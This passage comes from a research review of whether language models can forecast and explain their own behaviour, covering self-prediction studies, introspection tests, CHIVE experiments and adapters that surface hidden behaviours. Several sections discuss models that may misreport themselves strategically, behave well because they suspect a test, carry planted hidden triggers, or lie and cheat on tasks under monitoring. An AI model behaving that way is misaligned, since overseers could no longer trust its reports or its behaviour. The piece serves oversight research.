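| A description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 | +0.10 (other models' answers about themselves) |
| The model's record in other conditions | +0.19 | not tested | +0.28 (Claude Sonnet 4 reading the same record) |
| The exact questions | +0.24 | +0.28 | +0.35 (other models' answers about themselves) |

The best predictor of a target model's behaviour was the average measured behaviour of the other models, with a correlation of +0.53. Calculating this average did not involve asking models questions about behaviour.

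Llama-3.3-70B's sycophancy results show how these numbers arise. From a description, Llama forecast a constant 0%, which scores zero. When it saw the exact questions and the pushback, it estimated a probability for each question, and the researchers averaged these by subject. The averages correlated with its real rates at +0.20, while the rates at which the other models gave in correlated with Llama's at +0.37. These correlations explain about 4% and 14% of the variance, so neither predicted Llama well. Llama was also less typical than most models. Across all the models, using the other models' rates as the predictor gave a correlation of +0.67 on sycophancy.

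The +0.35 for other models' answers comes from averaging several models' forecasts. Averaging cancels out some of their individual errors, so the result would tend to beat a single model's forecast even if no model had special information. A fairer test compares one model's answers with each model's behaviour in turn. Each model's answers correlated with its own behaviour at +0.27 and with other models' behaviour at +0.25. If the answers drew on information specific to the particular model, the first figure should be clearly higher.

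The results for the model's own record are similar. Claude Sonnet 4 may be a better analyst than the smaller models, so Blandfort and Pawar had six models read one another's records as well as their own. A model's predictions were no better when the record was its own (+0.24) than when it belonged to another model (+0.25). The useful information was in the record, and other models could extract it too.

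Poor questions can also produce low scores. Repeated predictions agreed closely with each other, so random variation in the answers does not explain the low scores. To check for concealment, Blandfort and Pawar borrowed a survey technique in which the respondent reports only how many of a list of behaviours it would engage in. Comparing the counts for lists with and without the sensitive behaviour gives an estimate of its rate without requiring any respondent to admit to it. In the six smaller models, these estimates had a correlation of 0.00 with actual behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge that they still cannot fully separate ignorance from strategic misreporting.

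A more serious worry is that the question about AI agents in general might also measure self-knowledge. Its prompt still described the situation to "you", so a model could simulate its own response and attribute it to agents in general. The researchers rewrote the surrounding text in the third person and found no difference. With the exact questions, predictions scored +0.37 about the model itself and +0.38 about agents in general. However, the model could still process the exam question itself. In one follow-up, models saw exam questions and predicted how a named model would score. Their predictions fitted their own results (+0.28) better than the named model's (+0.21). Blandfort and Pawar accept that this is a kind of privileged information, since working through a question engages the model's own processing, whoever the question is about. So the match between "you" and "AI agents in general"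 can't rule out self-simulation. The comparison across models is better evidence against it, because a model that simulates its own response should predict its own behaviour best.

### How much there is to know about one model

A model can only show self-knowledge where its behaviour differs from that of other models. Blandfort and Pawar estimate the model-specific share of behaviour as

1 − (r_pool / c)²

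where r_pool is the correlation between a model's rates and the average of the other models, and c is the noise ceiling. If r_pool is 0.6 and the ceiling is 0.9, the share is 1 − 0.44 = 0.56.

For exam accuracy, the share was only about 0.04 because models largely agree on which subjects are hard, so a failure to find self-knowledge there means little. The share was 0.76 on DiscrimEval and about 0.97 for airline agents breaking the rules. On DiscrimEval, where the models saw everything that defined the condition, their predictions scored +0.26 both for themselves and for agents in general. This is stronger evidence for the generic view because there was model-specific behavior to predict. The airline result (+0.11) is harder to interpret because the model saw only the start of a long conversation and there were just seven conditions to rank.

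One analysis is consistent with some self-knowledge. After controlling for the other models' behaviour, forecasts made from the exact questions still correlated with the model's own behaviour at +0.12 (confidence interval +0.05 to +0.20). Forecasts made from descriptions showed no detectable correlation after the same adjustment. The remaining +0.12 could also come from a careful reading of the questions that the average of the other models failed to capture.

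### The self appears as a favourable bias

Asking about "you" rather than AI agents in general changed the level of the forecasts. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, it lowered predictions made from a description by 15 percentage points and predictions made from the exact questions by 9 points. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, it raised the forecasts.

The answers suggest that a model asked "would you" tends to state a policy, such as "I would not", and give exactly 0, whereas a model asked about agents in general estimates a frequency. Among the six smaller models, 72% of answers about themselves were exactly 0, compared with 49% of answers about agents in general. More explicit wording can make this tendency worse. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite predicted on average that it would choose the high-scoring wrong answer 75% of the time, but its average prediction fell to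 0 when the prompt spelled out that this meant picking a wrong answer for points.

Blandfort and Pawar therefore recommend asking about agents in general as a less biased substitute. This removes most of the downward bias but doesn't bring the forecasts closer to the actual rates. With the exact questions, the average error was 24 points for agents in general and 23 points for the model itself. For reward hacking predicted from a description, forecasts about agents in general were 31 points too high on average, while forecasts about "you" were only 2 points too low. Forecasts about "you" can be more accurate because the model's bias in its own favor offsets its exaggerated picture of how badly AI systems behave.

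### Larger models

Frontier models did not clearly predict themselves better than the smaller ones. Blandfort and Pawar compared them on the four evaluations that consist of short text exchanges, because several frontier models never misbehaved in the longer evaluations. The frontier models' forecasts from a description scored 0.02 higher, with a confidence interval from −0.12 to +0.17, which is too wide to exclude a modest improvement.

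Reasoning improved the forecasts made from exact questions for two of the three frontier models. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the correlation rose by 0.19, but it rose by 0.28 for forecasts about AI agents in general. This suggests that reasoning helped the model work through the questions rather than giving it better access to itself. The study only covers low-effort reasoning, so longer reasoning could have a different effect.

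Some models may also have behaved well because they recognised the evaluation as a test, and the study cannot detect this. A model that said "I would not" and then never misbehaved could have been describing how it behaves when observed.

### What training on a model's own record changes

Most of these tests used models without special training, whereas Binder and colleagues trained theirs to predict themselves. Blandfort and Pawar therefore also fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour. Each training example contained a group of yes-or-no questions and a prompt to predict how many out of 100 such questions the model would answer with "yes". The correct reply was the rate the researchers had measured. They then tested whether each model could predict its bias towards "yes", meaning how much more often it affirmed a behaviour when that required answering "yes" than when it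 required answering "no".

Training considerably improved the models' forecasts on groups of questions they had not seen. The correlation between Llama-3.3-70B's forecasts and its behaviour rose from +0.46 to +0.93. But training also changed the pull that the models were learning to predict, by about 27 points for Llama and 5 for Gemma-4-31B. Blandfort and Pawar call this a fixed-point problem, because each round of training teaches the model about a version of itself that the training then changes. In their figures, the trained Llama's forecasts fitted its new behaviour (+0.93) better than its old behaviour (+0.74), although they say it partly describes the model it used to be. Only Qwen2.5-72B's forecasts clearly fitted its old behaviour better.

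The improvement generalised little. On DiscrimEval, Llama's forecasts from a description improved by 0.22, but the other models' behaviour also became a better predictor of Llama's, by 0.13, because training had made Llama more typical. Only the remaining gain of about 0.09 might be specific to Llama. The other evaluations showed no consistent gain.

They also repeated Binder and colleagues' training, with 30,000 examples about single prompts. Llama's accuracy at predicting properties of its own responses rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but its score for forecasting rates from descriptions barely changed, from +0.18 to +0.19. The pattern was similar in three other models. This helps to reconcile the two views, because a model can learn to predict its response to a given prompt and still be poor at predicting how it behaves across situations.

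Blandfort and Pawar suggest a reason, which they label as interpretation. When a model processes a single prompt, the information that determines its response is already in the network, and training only has to connect that information to the forecast. A rate across many situations isn't present in any single pass through the network, so the model can only learn it as a memorised fact.

### Similarity as an alternative to self-access

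The generic view does not easily explain Binder and colleagues' main result, that each model predicted its own words much better than an outsider did. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) argue in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* that similarity alone could produce such an advantage. A model therefore shows self-access only if it predicts itself better than an almost identical outsider does.

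They looked for such an advantage in 21 open-source models with between 1.5 and 405 billion parameters. Some were near twins, trained in the same way from different random starting points. One experiment used pairs of sentences that differ only in a feature that makes one of them ungrammatical. For each pair, the researchers measured the model's direct preference:

ΔDirect = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

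where P(S) is the probability the model assigns to a sentence. If it considers the first sentence ten times as likely, ΔDirect is about 2.3 in natural logarithms. They then asked the model questions such as which sentence was better English and measured how strongly it preferred one answer over the other. This gave a second score, ΔMeta.

If a model has privileged access to its own probabilities, its ΔMeta should follow its own ΔDirect more closely than a near twin's, but it did not. The correlation between the two measures never exceeded 0.25, even within a single model. Once Song and colleagues controlled for how similar two models' direct preferences were, a model's ΔMeta had no extra correlation with its own ΔDirect. The models judged grammar well by either measure, so they had understood the questions.

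A second experiment, on choosing the next word, had the same outcome. It included nonsense sentences and random strings of words, where shared knowledge of the right answer can't explain agreement between models.

These results weaken any inference from a self-advantage over a very different model. Llama 70B and GPT-4o come from different companies, and Binder and colleagues did not compare either with a nearly identical model. But Song and colleagues' experiments do not directly test self-prediction. "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" is a question about English, and a model could answer it well without using the probabilities it would assign to the sentences. Song and colleagues also used models without special training, and Binder and colleagues' models showed no clear ability to predict themselves before such training. Song and colleagues acknowledge this difference and the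 possibility that larger, closed models would do better.

### When an outsider can read the same evidence

The dispute over sampling temperature arises from the same concern. Comsa and Shanahan (2025) argued that a model that correctly infers its own temperature shows a minimal form of introspection. But another model that reads the same text can infer the temperature just as well. Song and others, in a different 2025 paper, require a self-report to be more reliable than any method a third party could use with the same amount of computation. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* similarly requires that the link between an internal state and the report not run through the model's own output.

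Part of the disagreement is about what "introspection" means. Some philosophers hold that people learn about their own minds largely by interpreting their own behaviour, and a model that reads what it has written does something comparable. *Can LLMs Introspect?* accepts this as a recognised notion of introspection, but one that is easier to satisfy. The method is of little use for forecasting, because a model that predicts its answer before giving it has no answer to read yet.

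An outsider may even be able to infer facts about a model's internal activations from the input alone. Ji-An and colleagues (2025) sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's activations. After seeing sentences with their group labels, the model could label new ones, which looked like knowledge of its own activations. *Can LLMs Introspect?* reports that a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the labels, matched or beat the model using only the vectors that represent the words before the network processes them in context. In a related test, the paper used a classifier trained on random labels to define an arbitrary pattern in the activations. The model's accuracy in predicting that pattern fell almost to the level of always guessing the most common label.

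The probe did equally well on a task about conflicting beliefs. The task asks a model to predict how strongly its internal state favours a fact it learned, such as Paris being the capital of France, when the prompt claims that the capital is Rome. Llama 3-70B predicted the right category 46% of the time for the learned fact and 54% for the false claim. A probe that received only the words "France" and "Rome" scored 50% and 55%. This shows that the task doesn't require access to internal states, though the model might still have used them.

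Jack Lindsey's experiments in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* avoid this problem by changing the network directly. He added the activation pattern for a concept to a model's internal state and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. An outsider could not have inferred the concept from the prompt. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time.

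*Can LLMs Introspect?* accepts that the injection test meets the condition of privileged access, but questions what the models detect. The researchers added a condition in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept, and left its activations unchanged. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had both passed a version of the original test, often still reported an injected thought. They couldn't tell prompting from injection even when the researchers offered "manipulated by the prompt" as an answer. They may have noticed only that something was unusual. The researchers could not test Lindsey's Claude models. In another of Lindsey's experiments, those models could repeat the text of a prompt while also reporting a concept injected over it.

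Lindsey interprets self-prediction as a model having access to its own learned abstractions without being aware of them, a view that falls between the two camps. If a forecast depends on abstractions particular to one model, that model should predict itself better than an outsider can. Binder and colleagues found this for forecasts of letters and words, but Blandfort and Pawar did not find it for forecasts of rates.

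### Looking only where models disagree

If models behave alike most of the time, an average over all questions could hide a real self-advantage. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) looked for one by training probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. The probes used the internal states of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B as each model processed the question. The study compared a probe on the target model's own states with probes on the other models' states.

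Across all questions, the model's own states offered no consistent advantage. But any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions, so a probe that had only learned to predict when Gemma would be right would also predict Llama's success well. Ashuach and colleagues therefore tested the same probes on just the questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On these questions, a model's own states gave better predictions in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset. On mathematics, they gave no advantage even where the models disagreed. The researchers suggest that success on a factual question depends on which facts a particular model has learned, while the difficulty of a mathematical problem can be detected from the states of any model that processes it.

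The factual advantage was small. The researchers measured accuracy as the chance that a probe would rank a question the model got right above one it got wrong, so guessing scores 0.5. In a version of the test with a larger fourth model, the probe on Gemma's own states scored 0.034 higher than the best outside probe on one trivia dataset. That gain was 6.8% of the distance from the outside probe's score to a perfect score. These figures imply scores of about 0.50 for the outside probe and 0.53 for Gemma's own.

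The test also puts the outside probes at a disadvantage. On these questions, the outside model is right exactly when the target is wrong, so anything a probe has learned about the outside model's success will mislead it. The same disadvantage applied in mathematics, where no self-advantage appeared, so it probably doesn't fully explain the self-advantage found elsewhere.

These probes measure information in a network's internal states, which a model may be unable to put into words. On DiscrimEval, one of the evaluations where Blandfort and Pawar's models differed most, the models predicted their own behaviour no better when asked about "you" than when asked about AI agents in general.

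## The case for training self-prediction against checked experiments

The dispute over privileged access is about where a forecast comes from, but a developer deciding whether to rely on one may care more about how often it is right. People plan around weather forecasts without asking whether the forecaster knows something other forecasters don't, because anyone can compare past forecasts with the weather. On the third view, people can come to trust self-predictions in the same way. Researchers change a model's prompt, measure how its answers change, train the model to predict such results, and test it on changes it has not seen. Accurate predictions are useful even if another model could have made them.

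This only works if the training carries over to new situations, and Blandfort and Pawar's training on behavioural records mostly did not. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen and colleagues describe a similar weakness in earlier work, which relied on planted hints. A researcher adds a cue to a question, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and the model learns to tell whether the cue changed its answer. The task has only one possible cause and one possible effect, so a model could do well and still be poor at explaining anything else. Karvonen and colleagues therefore built CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), a pipeline that finds unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations and runs experiments to identify its cause.

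### From an odd answer to a checked claim

CHIVE takes most of its prompts from real conversations between users and chatbots and samples 30 responses to each from the model under study. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and looks for an unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It then writes a yes-or-no question to check whether a single response shows the behaviour. The question's wording stays fixed so that rates from different experiments are comparable.

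Opus then edits the prompt to test possible causes. After each edit, the pipeline samples 30 new responses, and another model answers the fixed question for each one. A thorough investigation includes 10 to 15 such experiments. A judge model then scores how well the experiments support the proposed explanation on a scale from 1 to 10. The researchers keep investigations that score at least 8.

In one investigation, Google's Gemma-3-27B explained an animation script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by max, rounds down, and adds min. For randomNum(10, 2), the random part is a whole number from 0 to 9, so the result lies between 2 and 11. Gemma traced these steps correctly, but in 26 of 30 responses it then described the range as if max were the upper limit. When Opus renamed the parameters to a and b and changed nothing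 else, 1 of 30 responses contained the error.

Other edits supported the idea that the names were misleading Gemma:

| Edit to the prompt | Responses with the wrong range | Shift | Claim the edit could support |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | – | – |
| Rename max and min to a and b | 3% | 83 points | True |
| Rename them to range and offset | 20% | 67 points | True |
| Rename them to upper and lower | 57% | 30 points | Neither |
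| Ask Gemma to find bugs | 43% | 43 points | Neither |
| Add a comment explaining what max and min do | 73% | 13 points | False |
| Remove the rest of the script | 93% | 7 points | False |

The last column shows how Karvonen and colleagues turn experiments into test questions. Each claim states that a particular edit would change the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They label a claim true if the measured shift was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and they discard anything in between. Each investigation supplies up to two true claims and two false ones. The false claims are plausible, because Opus had selected those edits as promising enough to test.

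The gap between 15 and 50 allows for sampling noise. With 30 responses per rate, the difference between two rates near 50% has a standard error of about 13 points. To save money, the researchers used only ten responses per rate for the training data, which raises the standard error to about 22 points, so some training labels are probably wrong.

They don't treat the written explanations as ground truth. In the Gemma investigation, asking for bugs halved the error rate, yet the report lists as refuted the hypothesis that Gemma had noticed the problem but kept quiet to be helpful. The measured rates are still valid even if Opus interprets them badly.

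For the main evaluation, the researchers also removed behaviours without a clear cause, such as a heroine's name changing from Sarah to Anna after any small edit. This filter removed between a third and two-thirds of the claims, so the main results cover behaviours with a fairly clear cause.

### Training a model on its own experiments

In training, the model sees the original prompt, its own response and one claim, which includes the measured rate of the behaviour and a description of the edit. It replies Yes or No, and the training adjusts only that reply. In the Gemma example, the model would see that about 87% of responses misstate the range, and would answer whether renaming the parameters to a and b would shift that figure by 30 points or more.

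The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 claims based on investigations by Opus, and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000 claims based on investigations it had run on itself. The second setup matters because a model that learns from a stronger investigator might improve just by absorbing that investigator's judgment, and the developer of the most capable model would have no stronger investigator to use.

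Both models became much better at judging claims from investigations they had not trained on, including claims from a different source, simulated safety-testing conversations generated by a tool called PETRI. The researchers scored them by AUROC, the chance of ranking a true claim above a false one, which is 0.5 for guessing. They also gave the same transcripts and claims to Claude Opus 4.8, and the trained models came within 0.03 of its score on every set. On the unfiltered PETRI claims, the trained models beat it by 0.015 and 0.033, with most of the gain on behaviours with vague causes.

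Planted hints were a harder test of whether the skill carries over, because the training design included no hints. In one set of prompts, a user described a personal conflict and gave an opinion on who was in the wrong. In the other, an exam question came with a cue, such as a professor's opinion or a tick beside one option. The model had to say whether removing the hint would change its answer, which it would in half the cases. The accuracies below are calculated from the paper's rates of correct and mistaken "Yes" replies.

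| Model and hint | Before training | After training | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion | 50% | 86.5% | 77.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, exam cue | 50% | 65% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's opinion | 50% | 55.5% | 64.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, exam cue | 59% | 72% | 79.5% |

Before training, the small model replied Yes to almost every question about hints, while the large one almost always replied No. Training improved all four results, but unevenly. When the user's opinion had changed the large model's verdict, the trained model replied Yes only 11% of the time. It almost never replied Yes wrongly, so a Yes was informative, but a No was uninformative because the opinion had changed the verdict in about 47% of those cases. Its AUROC was better than these accuracies suggest, so it ranked the cases fairly well but its threshold for Yes was too high.

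The exam cues probably favour Opus. The cue sometimes pointed to the correct option, and an answer the model would have given even without the cue was more likely to be right. A predictor that knows the subject can use this pattern without knowing how the model responds to hints.

Training on recorded behaviour also has the fixed-point problem that Blandfort and Pawar describe, because the labels come from the model before training. Karvonen and colleagues added a penalty for drifting from the original model in ordinary conversation. Behaviour then changed about as little as it does when a model's weights are compressed to 4 bits, and the predictions were neither better nor worse. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) examines a case where behaviour does change. Suppose the original model answers A with a hint and B without it, but the trained model answers B both times. According to the labels,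 the hint matters, but it no longer affects the trained model's answer. The study reports that a model's learned explanations can follow its new behaviour even though the labels describe the old behaviour.

### Asking for the cause

A Yes or No about an edit helps only if someone has already thought of that edit. Asking the model why it gave an answer would be more useful, because it could name a cause nobody had considered. Karvonen and colleagues trained the same two models to give such explanations, using the written reports from the investigations.

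The results were much weaker. On the planted hints, the large model's accuracy at attributing its answer to the hint rose from 59% to 68%, slightly above Opus's 64%. The small model did not improve. It learned to attribute its verdict to the user's opinion whether or not the opinion had changed the verdict, doing so in 84% of the cases where it had and 82% of the cases where it had not.

The researchers also tested whether the explanations helped five other models judge claims about edits. The explanations helped the weaker models but made the strongest ones less accurate than when they read only the transcript. Their confident, specific statements about what would change the behaviour were often wrong. The researchers suggest that both tests may understate what the models learned, since the conversations were long and an explanation could be right without covering the particular edit in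 a claim. Even so, the explanations would sometimes have misled a developer who trusted them.

### Reasoning that lets a reader predict the answer

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained the reasoning a model writes before it answers, rather than a separate prediction. The model answers a question with and without a cue. A second model, the simulator, reads the reasoning from the version with the cue and predicts the first model's answer without the cue. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning until the simulator predicts correctly or ten attempts have been made. Training then rewards reasoning that led to correct predictions and penalises the rest.

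In one example, a woman asks whether she was wrong to eat her husband's last doughnut, and the prompt adds that the user thinks the answer is no. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b answered no both before and after training. Before training, it justified this by calling the offence minor. After training, it argued that eating the doughnut was inconsiderate and then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective", so a reader could tell that it would have answered yes without the user's opinion.

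This method gained 35 points on planted hints and only 2 in a more general setting, which Karvonen and colleagues cite as a warning about planted hints. Both figures are in Hase and Potts's paper, but they measure different things. The 35 points are a gain in the geometric mean of two rates: how often the simulator detects that a hint changed the answer, and how often it correctly says that a hint did not. Across four datasets, this gain ranged from 31 to 48 points. The 2 points are a gain in plain accuracy on related questions written by a language model, which might replace "most" with "least". Hase and Potts also trained separate models for the two settings, so the figures don't show how well skill with hints carries over to other questions.

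The comparison suggests that the general setting is harder. On two of its four datasets, the improvement came from changes in the models' answers, which became easier to predict even without the reasoning. Even in the hint setting, training on cues against an option, such as a note marking it as incorrect, raised the score only from 53% to 57%, while training on cues in favour of an option raised it from 34% to 72%.

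### Reports of hidden behaviour

The methods so far start from a response that someone has already seen, but an auditor may want to know what a model would do in untested circumstances. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) approached this by hiding behaviours in a model and then asking it about them.

They used seven versions of Qwen3-14B, each with a different hidden behaviour. One switched to French when the prompt contained a rare marker, another inserted French phrases, a third replied in the format of a computer terminal, and a fourth turned answers into requests for cooperation. The remaining three were trained on narrow data, but the effects spread beyond it. One was trained on false answers to trivia questions, one on fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and one on naming former German cities, after which it began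 to bring up German nationalism. An eighth version, the control, was trained on ordinary answers.

For each version, the researchers trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, to make the model report on itself. They first took the average difference between the network's activations on the version's training prompts and its activations on neutral prompts, which gave them a direction associated with the hidden behaviour. They then trained the adapter to keep the activations close to that direction while the model answered questions that never mentioned the behaviour, such as "Is there anything unusual about how you respond?". A further constraint kept the model describing the behaviour in English, since otherwise it might start answering in French.

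The test used 100 general questions with five responses to each. GPT-5.4-mini checked whether each response matched a one-sentence description of the hidden behaviour, and a question counted as a hit if any of its five responses matched. The average hit rate over all eight versions was 0.66, compared with 0.39 for Introspection Adapters, an earlier method that trains one adapter on many models and applies it to new ones. The earlier method's scores varied widely, from 1.00 on the model that inserted French phrases to 0.00 on the one that switched to French.

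Counting the best of five responses makes the reports look more reliable than they are. If each response had an independent 20% chance of matching, the hit rate would be 0.67. Twenty-nine percent of all responses confidently described a distinctive behaviour that the model did not have, compared with 59% for the earlier method. An auditor who didn't know the answer would have to work out which reports to believe. Six independent raters checked the judge's decisions, and their labels suggest that false reports fell by a smaller factor, between 1.3 and 1.7.

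The control is hard to interpret. It had no hidden behaviour, so the researchers counted a report of unusually thorough answers as a match. The model already reported this on 55% of the questions without any adapter, and the adapter raised the figure to 72%.

An auditor who has the training data could look for the behaviour there, so the reports are most valuable when they describe something the data doesn't show. For the model trained on false trivia, the judge classed 420 of 500 responses as correct descriptions of a general tendency to say untrue things, but the raters accepted only about 30% of the reports the judge had classed this way. A test on partly trained models gives better evidence that the reports reflect the model and not just its data. With the French-switching data, the hit rate stayed at or below 0.08 until the model had begun to switch languages reliably, then rose above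 0.50.

The models identify the behaviour but not the condition that triggers it. Kutsyk and Zieliński scored only the behaviour, and they found that correct reports often included an invented trigger. For example, a model might correctly say that it switches to French but wrongly add that it does so when a user greets it in Spanish. The invented trigger would mislead someone trying to learn what the model's answer depends on.

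### Why not just run the edited prompt?

Anyone who can ask a model whether an edit to its prompt would change its answer can usually make the edit and find out. Karvonen and colleagues accept this, and treat good performance on their test as a proxy for cases that nobody can check rather than as useful in itself. For example, a developer may want to know whether a model behaved well because it suspected it was being tested, even though it never said so. No edit to the prompt cleanly removes that suspicion. There is more reason to trust a method on such questions if it works on questions of the same form whose answers can be checked.

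The researchers also expect that coming up with possible causes will rarely be the hard part. They took four cases in which an interpretability tool, which reads a network's internal activations, had suggested a cause for a model's strange behaviour. They described only the behaviour to two older versions of Claude Opus. In every case, both models included that cause in their first three guesses at least 60% of the time. If that holds more widely, a predictor that can only say Yes or No could still help by picking out the right hypothesis from a list.

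The proxy argument is reasonable, but it depends on the uncheckable cases resembling the checkable ones. In CHIVE, the cause is always something in the text, such as a parameter name, so a predictor can succeed by reading the transcript carefully, as Opus did. Careful reading can't detect a suspicion that leaves no trace in the text, so a good record on parameter names is weak evidence that a model could report one.

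### Does it matter that this isn't introspection?

Karvonen and colleagues do not claim that their models introspect. They use "self-explanation" as a name for the task, and they found no self-advantage when they compared two small models. They offer two possible reasons why other studies did find one. The effect may be fragile, or a model may have to learn the general pattern of its behaviour before it can use any private information. Their varied examples would slow that learning, and the roughly 24,000 used for each model in this comparison may not have been enough. The comparison also used only the filtered claims, so it did not test whether private information helps with the vaguer behaviours, where the trained models did beat Opus.

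On the third view, the lack of an advantage is acceptable as long as the predictions are accurate. But it means a developer could train a different model to make them, or ask a stronger one. It also weakens the case for relying on self-predictions where nobody can check them, because private information would be most valuable there.

Access to a network's internal states does not necessarily help either. The researchers gave Opus 4.8 three tools for reading Gemma's activations, and none improved its predictions. Its AUROC was 0.814 from the transcript alone and between 0.808 and 0.812 with a tool. The tools often detected both the edited feature and the behaviour, but they almost never showed that one caused the other.

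*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reports a more favourable result for privileged access. The researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a separate "observer" role that runs on the same network as the assistant, and trained the observer to answer questions about the assistant's behaviour. Part of the training used CHIVE's method, with a reward for stating probabilities close to the measured rates. On tests of whether the assistant had misbehaved, for instance by lying under pressure or cheating on a coding task, the observer had a mean AUROC of 0.907. Two larger models trained on the same data scored 0.684 and 0.647, and the researchers attribute the gap to the observer's access to the assistant's internal computation.

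The two outsiders were weak competitors, however. A more capable model that read the transcripts without any of this training scored 0.828. The observer's lead over that model is about 0.08, compared with at least 0.22 over the outsiders. The tests also mostly concerned answers the assistant had already given, whereas CHIVE is about what a model would do with a prompt it has not yet answered.

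## Whether a model can state its whole distribution of answers

Suppose a model answers a question with A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%. To state this distribution, the model has to give all three answers in one response, with the correct percentage for each, whereas naming its most likely answer only requires it to produce A.

Repeated one-answer predictions can match a model's distribution of answers even if the model never states that distribution. Suppose a model answers A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%. If an experimenter asks it in 100 fresh conversations what it would answer, and each prediction is another sample from the same process, about 60 predictions will be A, 30 B and 10 C. The tally matches the distribution, but the experimenter did the counting, and no single response contained all three figures. Binder and colleagues used a tally like this to find that Llama 70B's forecasts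 roughly matched its real rates.

Accuracy on single answers also doesn't show whether a model can state its whole distribution. In the example, the prediction and the answer are independent draws from the same distribution, so they agree with probability 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46. A model that always predicted A would be right 60% of the time without ever mentioning B or C.

An online critic of Binder and colleagues' paper compared the model to a black box that returns whole numbers. Anyone can estimate how often each last digit comes up by running the box many times, but stating those rates without running it requires knowing something about how the box works.

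A language model may seem better placed than an observer of the box, because the probabilities of a one-token answer exist inside the network just before it answers. But the model doesn't write those numbers down. To report them, it would have to turn an internal 0.6 into the text "60%" while responding to a different prompt. Longer answers are harder still, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different texts that give the same answer. In the notation of *Sample What You Say* (2026), the probability of an outcome x is a sum over every response y that expresses it:

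π(x) = Σ_{y: φ(y) = x} P(y)

Here φ maps a response to its outcome. A model can answer the question without ever computing this sum.

### An early test with number sequences

Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity*, gave OpenAI's models number sequences with more than one valid continuation. For example, the number after 7, 11, 15 is 19 if the rule is 4x + 3, but another rule on the researchers' list gives 15 again. Each model continued the sequence in one conversation and wrote the rule as a line of Python in another. The number matched the rule in 67% of cases for text-davinci-003, 75% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 82% for GPT-4. The researchers estimate that these figures would have been between 9% and 15% if the models had picked at random among valid answers each time.

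The models gave all of these answers at temperature 0, so the answers show only each model's top choice. The researchers also checked whether text-davinci-003, the only model whose token probabilities they could read, ranked the other valid answers above every invalid one. It almost always did for continuations, but it did so at most 30% of the time for rules, which they presented as multiple-choice options.

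Bartsch and colleagues conclude that models usually place significant weight on the alternatives, but an alternative can rank high and still be very improbable. The median log-probability was about −13.8 for valid continuations the model had not chosen and −20.7 for invalid ones. If these are natural logarithms, as OpenAI's interface normally reports, the probabilities are about one in a million and one in a billion. A typical valid alternative was therefore about a thousand times as likely as a typical invalid one, but a user sampling at temperature 1 would still almost never have seen it.

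When asked to list all possible answers, the models gave few wrong answers but left out many right ones, covering at most 41% of the valid continuations and 49% of the valid rules. Recall improved with more worked examples in the prompt.

When the models judged whether their own rule and number were consistent, the two weaker ones were overconfident and GPT-4 was underconfident. Bartsch and colleagues treat this as poor self-assessment, but the errors could just be bad arithmetic, because their prompt only asked whether a given sequence fitted a given function and didn't say that the model had produced either. The request for a list has a similar problem, because the possible answers to a question are not necessarily the ones a model would give.

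### How to compare a summary with a set of answers

*SelfReflect*, by Michael Kirchhof and colleagues, most of them at Apple, is a more thorough test. It lets the model describe its distribution in prose, for instance by writing that the main city of France is probably Paris but could be Toulouse or Marseille. This makes scoring difficult, because the researchers have to compare one text with a set of sampled answers.

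Their solution is to ask how well each would help someone predict a further answer. If A is the set of samples, S the summary and B another answer from the same model, an ideal summary satisfies

p(B | A) = p(B | S)

In other words, anyone who has read the summary can predict the next answer as well as someone who has read the samples. The researchers show that, under mild conditions, this is equivalent to both readers making the same predictions for each missing word in B, which the researchers can measure.

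They sample 50 answers to a question, then draw another answer and remove a word from it, as in one of the paper's illustrations, "The first Australian Prime Minister Edmund _ was elected in 1901". A judge model, Qwen2.5 7B, predicts the missing word once from the summary and once from the 50 answers. In this illustration, it gives "Barton" 70% and "Deakin" 28% from the summary, and "Barton" 78% and "Deakin" 18% from the answers.

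The score is the 1-Wasserstein distance between the two sets of probabilities, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one into the other. Lower scores are better. If all words are treated as equally far apart, the score equals the total variation distance, which is about 0.09 here. The researchers average the score over the words in 50 further answers, excluding very common words, and over 1,000 questions from each of three question sets.

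To test the measure, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote summaries of known quality. An accurate summary scored better than one with altered facts in 99% of pairs, and better than a correct but incomplete one in 93%. A language model asked to judge the summaries directly preferred the complete summary to the incomplete one only 47% of the time, no better than chance. In a separate study, human raters chose between pairs of summaries. The measure agreed with their majority choice almost as well as the raters agreed with each other (0.69 and 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement).

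The measure is less sensitive to the rates a summary gives than to which answers it includes. When two summaries listed the same answers and only one gave percentages, the one with percentages scored better in 80% of pairs. When that summary used words such as "most likely" instead of percentages, it scored better in 73% of pairs.

### Twenty models, with and without their own samples

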